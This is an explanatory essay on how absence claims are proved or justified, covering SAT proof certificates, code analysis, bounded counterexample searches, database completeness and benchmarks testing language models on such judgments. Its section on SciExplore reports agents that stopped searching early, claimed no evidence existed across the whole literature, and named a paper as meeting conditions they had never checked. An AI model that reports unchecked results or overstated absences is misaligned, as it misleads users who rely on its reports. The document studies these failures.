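When nobody can find a small obstacle, a computer may still produce a proof that another program can check. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) shows that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5), and that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. A computer can check a successful split in a second, but the impossibility result rules out more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to split the first 7,825 numbers.

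Heule and colleagues turned the question into a Boolean formula. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is in one group and false if it is in the other. For each triple, two conditions prevent its three variables from being all true or all false. A program then searched for a satisfying assignment and recorded its steps as a series of extra conditions. Each extra condition must pass a mechanical test showing that it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. If the series ends in a contradiction, the original formula has no satisfying assignment.

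The paper illustrates this with eight conditions on four variables:

1. a or b or not c
2. not a or not b or c
3. b or c or not d
4. not b or not c or d
5. a or c or d
6. not a or not c or not d
7. not a or b or d
8. a or not b or not d

There are 16 assignments, but the proof needs only three steps.

- **Add "not a".** Reversing all four values turns any solution into another solution. So if there is a solution at all, there is one in which a is false.
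- **Add "b".** If b were false as well as a, condition 1 would make c false, condition 5 would make d true, and condition 3 would fail.
- **Reach a contradiction.** With a false and b true, condition 8 makes d false, condition 5 makes c true, and condition 4 fails.

The proof for 7,825 uses the same kinds of steps on a much larger scale. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on a cluster with 800 processor cores. The proof was almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000.

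Every valid split of the first 7,824 numbers puts 5,180 and 5,865 together in one group, and 625 and 7,800 together in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't join either group. A reader can confirm both triples on a calculator, but only the long computation shows that every valid split separates the pairs this way.

Accepting such a proof means trusting the program that checked it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how researchers rebuilt the proof and ran it through a checker that was itself proved correct, which took 2,608 processor-days. They also confirmed that the million cases covered every possibility. The formula must still represent the original question correctly, but Heule and colleagues' program for writing it has 19 lines, so a sceptical reader can check that part by hand.

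An exhaustive search that produces no proof is weaker evidence. One example is the search for a projective plane of order 10, which would consist of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. Any two points would lie on exactly one line, and any two lines would meet at exactly one point. In 1989 Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz reported that a long computer search had found no such plane, and a second search in 2011 also found none. Both searches used specially written code and produced no certificates, so a bug could have caused them to miss a plane.

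*A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020; published at a conference in 2021) repeated the work with general-purpose solvers that write proofs. The new search also found no plane, but its intermediate counts differed from those of 1989. At one stage, both searches counted the ways to fill in part of a grid representing the plane, starting from 45 different cases. The totals differed by less than 0.1%, with 639,624 in 1989 and 639,075 in the new work, but there were larger errors in eight of the cases. In one, the 1989 search counted 662 partial grids where there were 168. In another, it counted 5,958 where there were 8,040, so it apparently missed about 2,000 grids, any of which might have led to a plane. The earlier code and data no longer exist, so nobody can find out what went wrong.

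The main proofs from the new search total about 110 tebibytes. Checking them took 33,000 core-hours, roughly twice as long as producing them, so the benefit of these certificates is that a checker doesn't have to trust the search program. Bright and colleagues don't call their work a fully formal proof, because it relies on a theorem from a 1974 doctoral thesis that had no computer-checked proof and on scripts that nobody had verified.

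### Names and behaviour in code

To check the claim that a codebase has no function named parse_date, a program can extract every function name and sort the names alphabetically. If parse_duration comes directly after parse_csv, there is no parse_date. The list has to include names created by importing or assigning a function, since an import can rename somebody else's function to parse_date.

Code that creates names while it runs can defeat the listing. These two lines of Python, for example, create a function called parse_date:

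```python
for kind in ("date", "time"):
    globals()["parse_" + kind] = make_parser(kind)
```

The text "parse_date" doesn't appear in them, so a text search would miss the function. Running the program and listing the names in its memory would find it, but only if that run had executed the loop.

"No function validates dates" is a different claim, because it concerns what functions do. Consider this one:

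```python
def clean_row(row):
    row["day"] = datetime.strptime(row["day"], "%Y-%m-%d")
    return row
```

If the day is "2026-02-30", the function stops with an error, because February has no 30th. So it rejects invalid dates, even though its name doesn't suggest it. An AI coding assistant that searches for "validate" and finds nothing has shown only that the code doesn't contain that word.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it has a given behaviour, apart from trivial cases. But a particular repository may still be small enough to check by hand. If it has only 40 functions, someone can read them all and compare each with an exact definition of "validates".

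An absence can also be proved when the behaviour requires something that would appear in a complete list. A WebAssembly module, a program compiled to run inside a browser or another host, can open a network connection only through functions that it imports from the host. If its import list is empty, no function in the module opens a network connection, whatever the functions are called. The import list can't be used to prove that no function validates dates, because a function can do that with ordinary arithmetic.

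### Counterexamples below a limit

A computer can prove that a conjecture about whole numbers has no counterexample below a million by checking every number in that range. This doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, because any search covers only finitely many numbers.

Pólya's conjecture is a well-known case in which one of the two claims was true and the other false. It concerns how many prime factors a whole number has, counting repeats, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and 1 has none. The conjecture, which George Pólya considered in 1919, was that for any n from 2 onwards, the numbers from 1 to n with an even count never outnumber those with an odd count. For n = 10 the two groups tie, with 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 in the even group and 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 in the odd group.

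*A Note on Pólya's Observation Concerning Liouville's Function* (Brent and van de Lune, 2011) recounts that Pólya checked this up to 1,500 and that D. H. Lehmer extended the check to 600,000 in 1956. Two years later C. B. Haselgrove proved the conjecture false without producing a counterexample. His proof suggested there was one near 1.8 × 10³⁶¹, but in 1960 Sherman Lehman found a much smaller one, 906,180,359. *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function* (Tanaka, 1980) established that the smallest is 906,150,257, more than a thousand times Lehmer's limit.

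Random checks would have done badly too. Tanaka's counts imply about 305,000 counterexamples below one billion, or 0.03% of the numbers. Someone who tested 1,000 random numbers in that range would have about a three in four chance of missing them all.

In 1942, well before Lehmer's computation, A. E. Ingham showed that the conjecture would imply a surprising numerical relationship between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. This gave mathematicians reason to doubt the conjecture, even though every number tested so far had agreed with it.

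A bounded search can complete a proof if a theorem covers everything beyond the search's limit. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number above 10²⁷ is the sum of three primes. He and David Platt had checked the odd numbers from 7 to beyond 8 × 10³⁰ by computer. Together the two results prove the statement for every odd number greater than 5.

A conjecture can also be false even when nobody can give a counterexample. Odlyzko and te Riele refuted a conjecture about a sum closely related to Pólya's in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, but gave no explicit number at which the conjecture fails. After their proof, a report that "nobody has exhibited a counterexample" would still have been accurate, but it would not have supported the conjecture.

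### Constructions that settle a conjecture

When somebody does produce a counterexample, it may be short enough to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that move points around using polynomials. A function's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function is reversible and so never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on social media and credited Anthropic's Fable model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the formula, which sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

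- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can confirm with simple arithmetic that (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both go to (0, 2, 0). Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* notes that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm. The example refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open.

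The Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes (flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions), could also be refuted by a single example. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter is never more than n − d, where n is the number of facets (flat sides) and d is the number of dimensions. A cube has six facets and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart, which is exactly the limit. Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture with a polytope in 43 dimensions. The smallest known counterexample now has 19 dimensions, according to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*.

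Mathematicians then turned to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) states it as the claim that some polynomial in d and n bounds every polytope's diameter. No single polytope can refute this, because a large enough polynomial will always bound its diameter. A refutation needs an infinite family of polytopes and a proof that their diameters outgrow every polynomial.

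OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on November 24, 2026. The paper, written by an internal AI model, is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*) and comes with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because of the Lean certificate. Her belief is reasonable if someone has confirmed that the Lean statement matches the conjecture.

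Searching small polytopes would never have settled the conjecture. Huiberts cites an AI system's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, too many for anyone to write the shape out. Experts had remained unsure whether the conjecture was true, even after a long time without a counterexample. In 2010 Kalai ran an online collaboration that tried both to prove and to disprove it, and Huiberts recalls that most researchers would not have bet on either outcome.

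### Which proof to try

1. If somebody decides what belongs to the domain, as a zone owner does, ask for their list. If it is sorted, two neighbouring entries are enough.
2. If the list is complete and short enough, read all of it or have a program do so, and give its version and date with the answer.
3. If the claim is that no arrangement satisfies a set of exact rules, look for a small obstacle, such as an odd cycle or three shifts with two qualified nurses.
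4. If there is no obvious obstacle, use a solver that writes a proof, check the proof with a separate program, and read the encoding yourself.
5. For code, decide whether the claim is about a name or a behaviour. A list of names can settle the first, after a check for names created at run time. The second requires reading the functions or finding a bottleneck that the behaviour has to pass through.
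6. For an infinite domain, state how far the search went, and claim more only if a theorem covers the rest.
7. If none of these applies, as with most claims about published research, don't present the absence as proved. Check how much of the domain the evidence covers.

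## Second check: does the evidence cover everything the claim covers?

When nobody can prove an absence outright, there is usually some evidence for it, such as a list, database or page of search results that doesn't contain the thing. Whether a missing entry supports a "no" depends on what the source was meant to include.

### Two ways to read a missing entry

Anything a source doesn't list is false under the closed-world reading and unknown under the open-world reading. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, illustrate the difference with a small database entry for Marie Curie that gives Poland as her only citizenship. If someone asks whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". The "no" happens to be right, but the closed-world answer for France would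 also be "no", which is wrong because Curie did hold French citizenship.

The closed-world reading suits a university's enrolment records, since nobody becomes a student without signing up. It doesn't suit a general database such as YAGO, which nobody expects to contain every American. The open-world reading avoids false denials, but someone who applies it strictly can never answer "no".

Users can also get one reading when they expect the other. People usually treat data in RDF, a common format for such facts, as incomplete. But SPARQL, the standard language for querying it, treats the data as complete, as *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements* (2014) points out. A query for physicists without a Nobel Prize will therefore also return any winner whose prize is missing from the data.

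A completeness statement fixes this by marking the part of a source where the closed-world reading is safe. Let K be the database and Kⁱ an imaginary ideal version that contains every true fact. K is complete for a pattern σ when:

σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

In words, the real database and the ideal one return the same entries for that pattern. The pattern can be narrow. The doctoral thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) gives the example of a source that is complete for acting roles in films directed by Tarantino. Anyone missing from that part of the source didn't act in a Tarantino film, while a missing entry elsewhere still means "unknown".

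To give correct answers to a negative question, a source has to be complete only for the part being negated. Suppose someone asks a film database which actors have never won an Oscar. If the database lists every Oscar winner, every name it returns is correct, even if the database leaves out thousands of other actors.

A trustworthy count can do the same job, as the stated total of four agents did for the FutureHouse platform. It can also show how incomplete a list is. If a reliable source puts Curie's awards at 37 and the entry lists two, or about 5%, an award's absence from the entry is very weak evidence that she didn't receive it. Without a count, database builders sometimes assume that an entry with at least one value for a property has them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this assumption raised the accuracy of automatically generated denials by 27% in one evaluation. The assumption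 fails for Curie's citizenship, because the entry lists only one of three values.

Completeness statements are scarce. Wikidata, a public database with more than 100 million items, lets editors record that a property has no value, as they did for Angela Merkel's children, but Razniewski and colleagues put the number of such records at only about 20,600. A completeness statement is also a claim of absence, because it says that nothing in the domain is missing from the list. Whoever makes it needs some way of knowing that, and the domain has to be well defined. Nobody could vouch for a complete list of Albert Einstein's hobbies, since it isn't clear whether eating chocolate counts as one.

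### The scope-containment rule

Evidence that doesn't contain the thing justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for its own scope and that scope contains the whole scope of the question. Byoungjae Min and colleagues state the rule formally in *When Absence Is Evidence*. With S(q) for the scope of the question and S(E) for the scope of the evidence:

"no" is justified ⇔ E is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

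If either condition fails, the answer is "unknown". The question in their example is whether any paper, in any track of a fictional conference called MLConf 2024, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The evidence is a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. Only the description of the list changes across the three versions of the example.

| Description of the list | Complete for its own scope? | Scope contains the question's? | Answer |
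|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search, all tracks | No | Doesn't matter | Unknown |
| Official title index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official title index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

The search results fail the first condition because matching papers may fall outside the top 20. The official main-track index has no gaps, but a workshop paper could have the phrase in its title. Someone with only that index can either get the indexes of the other tracks or narrow the claim to "no main-track paper", which the index justifies.

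The evidence can cover more than the claim does, but not less. A complete index of all 2024 machine-learning conferences would justify the "no" about MLConf, but a complete index of MLConf alone wouldn't justify a "no" about all of those conferences.

### Testing language models on the rule

Min and colleagues built a benchmark, CROWN-QA, to test whether language models follow this rule. The main part has 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples about student records, grant eligibility, drug contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. The two examples in a pair share the same question and facts, which never support a "yes". Only the description of the coverage differs, so "no" is right for one example and "unknown" for the other. A model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets half the examples right but never a whole pair.

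In half of the pairs, the "unknown" example has partial evidence. In the other half, its evidence is complete for the wrong scope, such as a different period, a smaller part of the collection, a different population or a different attribute. The benchmark also expresses coverage in four ways:

- Explicitly, as in "this is the complete list".
- In a paraphrase, as in "the official registry of all X".
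- Implicitly, through the type of source. A "master index" counts as complete and a "highlights digest" as partial.
- Adversarially, by mentioning a complete source prominently without establishing that the facts on display cover the question.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B with seven prompts. The plain prompt asked only whether the absence justified a negative answer. Four prompts stated the rule, alone or with an instruction to reason step by step, to answer "unknown" when in doubt, or to review a first answer. The last two asked the model to write the scopes in a "certificate", one with step-by-step reasoning and one without.

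Each cell in the results below contains two percentages. The first is the over-closure rate, or how often the model answered "no" when the right answer was "unknown". The second is the under-closure rate, or how often it answered "unknown" when the right answer was "no".

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
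| Rule, step by step | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, with review | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate, step by step | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

With the plain prompt, all three models over-closed more than they under-closed. Claude Haiku 4.5 got both examples right in 47.6% of pairs. Gemma did so in 23.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing each answer at random.

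The models did worst when only the type of source indicated that the evidence was partial. In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the evidence is three titles without that phrase. The complete version attributes the titles to the master index for the proceedings, and the partial version attributes them to the highlights digest. Across such pairs, the models mostly answered "no" to both versions. On the partial versions with the plain prompt, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 24.7% of the time, Haiku 13.1% of the time, and Gemma never in 312 cases. On the complete versions, the models correctly answered "no" between 86.5% and 100% of the time.

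The models failed on the digest, where "unknown" is right whether or not the sentence saying the master index lists these titles rules out others. One could object that it doesn't strictly rule them out, but that would cast doubt only on the "no" for the master index.

### What the prompts changed

Stating the rule reduced over-closure in all three models but raised under-closure in Haiku and Gemma. Adding the instruction to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut Qwen's over-closure from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%. Reviewing a first answer lowered Qwen's over-closure and raised its under-closure even further, and had the opposite effect on Gemma.

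Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful addition to the rule, but mainly when the evidence included a description of its coverage. When that description was explicit or paraphrased, the models got 94.9% to 100% of the pairs with partial evidence right. When the coverage was only implicit, Haiku got 15.1% right, Qwen 8.7% and Gemma 6.4%, and none of the seven prompts got any model above 17.6%. So these models can usually act on a statement that evidence is complete or partial, but they rarely infer this from the type of source. People who build search tools for models can help by including such a statement in the output, for example "top 20 results; there may be other matches".

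### The three-field certificate

The certificate prompt asks the model for three pieces of information instead of an answer:

1. The scope of the question.
2. What the evidence covers, and whether that coverage is complete, partial or unspecified.
3. Whether the evidence is complete for the whole question, as true or false.

A program then converts "true" into "no" and "false" into "unknown". For the main-track index, a correct certificate would give the question's scope as MLConf 2024 papers in all tracks, the evidence as a complete list of main-track papers, and the verdict as false.

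The certificates also show where the errors began. A script checked the three fields in order and assigned each error to the first field that didn't match the benchmark's records. Most often this was the second field, the coverage of the evidence, which accounted for 50.1% of Qwen's 858 errors, 45.4% of Haiku's 606 and 72.0% of Gemma's 1,438. About a quarter of each model's errors began with the scope of the question. In most of the rest, the model described both scopes correctly but still gave the wrong verdict. This happened in 30.7% of Haiku's errors and 1.3% of Gemma's. These figures describe what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their verdicts.

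A reviewer who gets such a certificate should therefore check the second field first, by opening the source to see what it includes. The model writes all three fields itself, so the certificate proves nothing until someone compares it with the source, though the reviewer can use it to see what to compare.

### Real documents

The second part of CROWN-QA uses real conference proceedings and US drug labels, in 533 sets of three. In one set, the question is whether Section 5 of the atropine label, "Warnings and Precautions", contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model receives either the full section, a single subsection about blood pressure, or the label's Highlights, which carry a notice that they omit some of the information needed to use the drug. The phrase appears in none of them, but only the full section justifies a "no".

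For the proceedings, the question covered two collections of papers, and partial evidence was again at least as hard as evidence that was too narrow in scope. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for 98.1% of the lists that were complete for only one collection, but for 27.8% of the lists that had some titles from both. Gemma's figures were 93.6% and 3.4%.

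Qwen did much better with the certificate prompt. It was right on 93.2% of the complete lists, all of the one-collection lists and 91.7% of the partial ones. But when its prompt stated only the rule, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, even when it had the complete list. A prompt that works for one model and one kind of document may therefore fail for another.

The study has other limits. All three models are small, and larger ones may do better. Min and colleagues also supplied the evidence and made sure it never supported a "yes", so the models never had to run a live search, which can fail in its own ways, or detect a match in what they read.

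### When the prompt says which reading to use

Models can also make mistakes when the prompt tells them exactly how to read a missing fact. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested six models on 320 scenarios, each under three instructions. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. Whether Service F may go live is "unknown" under an open-world instruction and "false" under a closed-world one. The third instruction declares only certain kinds of fact complete, and the answer is "false" if permission to go live is one of them.

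Five of the six models had trouble with the third instruction. When the prompt declared the relevant kind of fact complete, they correctly answered "false" in 5% (Llama 4 Scout) to 62% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of cases, and when they were wrong they usually answered "unknown". The sixth model, Llama 4 Maverick, was right almost every time, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

In a version where the same five models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, under-closure led them to ask for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where the record already justified a denial. Another version gave the models one complete source and one partial source. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in the partial source as a "no" in 29.7% of the relevant cases. Mistral Small made the opposite mistake and failed to conclude "no" from the complete source in 77.0%.

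The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't explain why one found mostly over-closure and the other mostly under-closure. But together they show that distrusting every "no" or every "unknown" won't correct the problem, so someone has to compare the scope of the evidence with the scope of the claim.

### A drug trial and a registry

Suppose an AI system claims that no trial has tested drug D for condition C, and its evidence is that ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, returned no matching record.

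As worded, the claim covers published and unpublished trials of every phase, from every country and year.

The scope of the registry is narrower. eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), the US regulation on registering trials, gives a checklist for drug trials that began on or after January 18, 2017. A trial must be on the registry if it meets all of these conditions:

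- It assigns participants to a treatment, so it isn't an observational study.
- It isn't a phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people.
- It studies a drug regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
- It has a US site, uses a drug exported from the US for the study, or has an FDA number for testing an investigational drug.

Similar conditions apply to older trials that began after September 27, 2007, or that were still running on December 26 of that year.

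The claim covers trials that the regulation doesn't, including those that ended in 2005, phase 1 trials, and trials that took place entirely in Japan with a Japanese-made drug and no FDA number. A new trial can also lawfully be absent for 51 days after it starts, because the sponsor has 21 days after enrolling the first participant to submit the details and the registry has another 30 days to post them. The National Library of Medicine runs the registry and says it doesn't contain all the clinical studies conducted in the United States. The answer to the original question is therefore "unknown".

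Narrowing the claim to trials that the law requires on the registry solves the problem of scope, but sponsors don't always register their trials, so the registry may still be incomplete. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) followed up 347 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016. Searches of several registries and Google found no registration for 20 of the trials (5.8%). The share was 2.8% for industry-sponsored trials and 9.0% for the others. Many of these trials may fall outside US law, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well sponsors comply with it.

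A literature search would have found few of the 20 missing trials, since only two had a journal article. Of all 249 trials with a journal article, 247 were in at least one registry. A search of all the main registries therefore supports "no published trial" much better than "no trial", at least for recent randomised trials like these.

| Claim | Is the registry complete for its scope? | Scope contains the question's? | Answer |
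|---|---|---|---|
| No trial anywhere has tested D for C | No | No | Unknown |
| No trial that US law requires on ClinicalTrials.gov has tested D for C | Probably not quite | Yes | Unknown, but "no" is more likely than before the search |
| ClinicalTrials.gov has no record of a trial of D for C, as of the search date | Yes | Yes | No |

For an old generic drug, probably nobody has a list that would justify the first claim. But if only one company has ever made a new drug, and has supplied it only for trials, the company's shipping records cover every trial that could have taken place.

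The third claim is true by definition of any registry that holds no such record. But an empty page of results doesn't establish that the registry holds none, because the search could have missed one.

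## Third check: could the search have missed it?

A search for drug D could miss a trial that ClinicalTrials.gov lists only under the code number the company used before the drug had a name. An AI system doing the search can also make mistakes in deciding whether to search at all, when to stop, and whether a result matches.

### The system never searched

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When Wired asked ChatGPT about it a few hours later, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the AI search service Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

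Wired attributed the errors to the models' training data, which ended in September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. But when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR infers that the first answer was wrong because ChatGPT hadn't used its search tool.

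Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots search for some questions and not others, and the companies don't disclose what determines this. The selection can go wrong for reasons a user wouldn't guess. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud".

An answer from memory also fails the check for coverage, since training data that ends in 2024 can't include an event in 2026. Such an answer usually has no links, or none to anything published after the supposed event. Perplexity's answer also contained the phrase "as of late 2025", which showed how old its information was. A user who sees any of these signs should ask again and tell the system to search.

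### The search stopped too soon

Some systems do search but give up after one or two attempts. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 103 research tasks, such as tracing an entry through several scientific databases or identifying a paper from a vague description. Experts wrote the tasks and checked that each had an answer, so a system that reported finding nothing was always wrong.

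In one task, an agent had to find mutations in the RNLS gene that researchers had linked to deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain. The agent ran two queries in nearly the same words, both combining the gene's name with amyloid deposition and PET, a type of scan. Nothing on the first page of results matched directly, so the agent stopped and reported that it could find no evidence in "the available scientific literature or public variant databases", a claim that covers millions of papers. Tang and colleagues suggest looking up amyloid deposits in a catalogue of genetic studies first, then checking which results involve RNLS.

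They write that agents "frequently" treat the lack of an immediate match as proof that something doesn't exist, but they don't say how often. The small models in CROWN-QA showed the same over-closure when their evidence was a partial list.

Systems that searched more tended to score higher. GPT-5.1 with a search tool averaged fewer than two searches per question and scored 21.6% overall. The best system, OpenAI Deep Research, searched more and scored 49.4%. These systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra searching helped. Adding a search tool raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 19.1% to 46.5% but left DeepSeek-V3.2's at 11.1%.

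People who stop early miss things as well. Tang and colleagues kept a question in their benchmark only if their annotators failed to answer it with a search engine within ten minutes, so every question in it has an answer that ten minutes of searching missed. They chose the questions to be hard, and most everyday questions are easier. But someone who asks whether an obscure result exists may well be asking a question this hard.

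Lists that agents compile can be very incomplete. In 18 of the tasks, the system had to build a comparison table like those in review articles, such as a table of studies that used a certain method of brain stimulation. The best system found only 30% of the items that belonged in the table. So if a user asks an agent for all the studies on a topic, a study's absence from the table is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

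Telling an agent to keep searching also carries a risk. After a long, unsuccessful search, some agents accepted a poor match and invented the missing details. One task was to find a paper with more than 50 references and five spectra in its sixth figure. The agent named a paper on a suitable topic and said it met both conditions, but had checked neither. A user could catch this by opening the paper and counting the references.

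An agent may also search only for its own first guess. Tang and colleagues observed that agents often guess an answer from memory and then run queries to confirm it. If the guess is wrong, even many queries may miss the relevant literature. So a reader should check how varied the queries are as well as how many there are. If they all contain the same two or three words, it is worth trying a synonym or a specialist database before accepting the "no".

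### The item was in view but went unnoticed

A system can also open the right document and miss information in it. In another *SciExplore* task, an agent had to give the number of participants in a study. It took the figure of 20 from the abstract and overlooked the explanation in the full text, which it had open, that only 18 people finished the experiment.

Noticing what a document lacks is even harder for language models. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines, so a reply of "nothing is missing" is a claim of absence. The 4,302 texts were poems, sequences of numbers and sets of code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

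Fu and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that really were missing. A model therefore can't score well by copying out the whole text. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40.0 on the code changes. In a comparison test, they added lines instead of removing them. The three models tested this way scored close to 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code changes.

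Their explanation is that a language model works by attending to parts of its input, and a gap gives it nothing to attend to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This supports the explanation but isn't a practical fix, since anyone who could place the markers would already know what was missing. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone looking for a single omission.

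These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had the same models at the top of its leaderboard in June 2026, so it doesn't show how well newer ones do.

Damaged text makes omissions harder to spot. Software that extracts text from PDFs sometimes puts spaces inside words, so that "international" becomes "int er nation al". Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, added such spaces to contracts, code changes and maths problems, then gave models the missing-lines test. On the contracts and maths problems, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku all got worse as spaces were added, did worst at moderate levels of damage, and partly recovered when a space separated every letter. Giving Gemini three worked examples with damaged contracts didn't solve the problem. An ordinary keyword search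 would miss a broken word too. Before relying on a "no" from a scanned or converted document, a reader can copy a paragraph out of it and check whether the words are intact.

In medicine, overlooked omissions can harm patients. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on 500 pairs of notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for a single error in one of them, which was either a missing fact or something added or altered.

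A checker succeeded if it scored the flawed note lower than its twin, which guessing would achieve half the time. Eight checker designs succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts were missing. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers didn't produce a usable detector. Doctors may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

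Replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller ones helped. The model listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. A version that ran in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the correct ones. A single-prompt version caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most omissions, and both failed when another part of the note restated the missing fact.

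The same approach works for other documents. To find out whether a contract lacks any standard clauses, a user should ask the model to list the standard clauses and, for each one, give its location or write "missing". If the model answers only "nothing is missing", it may not have checked each clause.

### The item was obscure or worded differently

In mathematics, AI systems have often found what people searched for and missed. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to collect them and track progress. By January 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them marked as solved.

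On this site, the label "open" meant in practice roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, according to a description quoted in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). A reader could easily take the label to mean that nobody had solved the problem.

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how this came to light. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. In the past he would have searched Google repeatedly until he found a reference, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him one. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician then working at OpenAI, later found published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions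 to another 11. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems already solved in the literature.

Over a week in December 2025, Google DeepMind then ran an agent built on its Gemini model on all 700 problems still marked as open. An automatic checker kept 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200, of which 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a misreading or a faulty statement of the problem, which left 13 that answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Those 13 fell into four groups.

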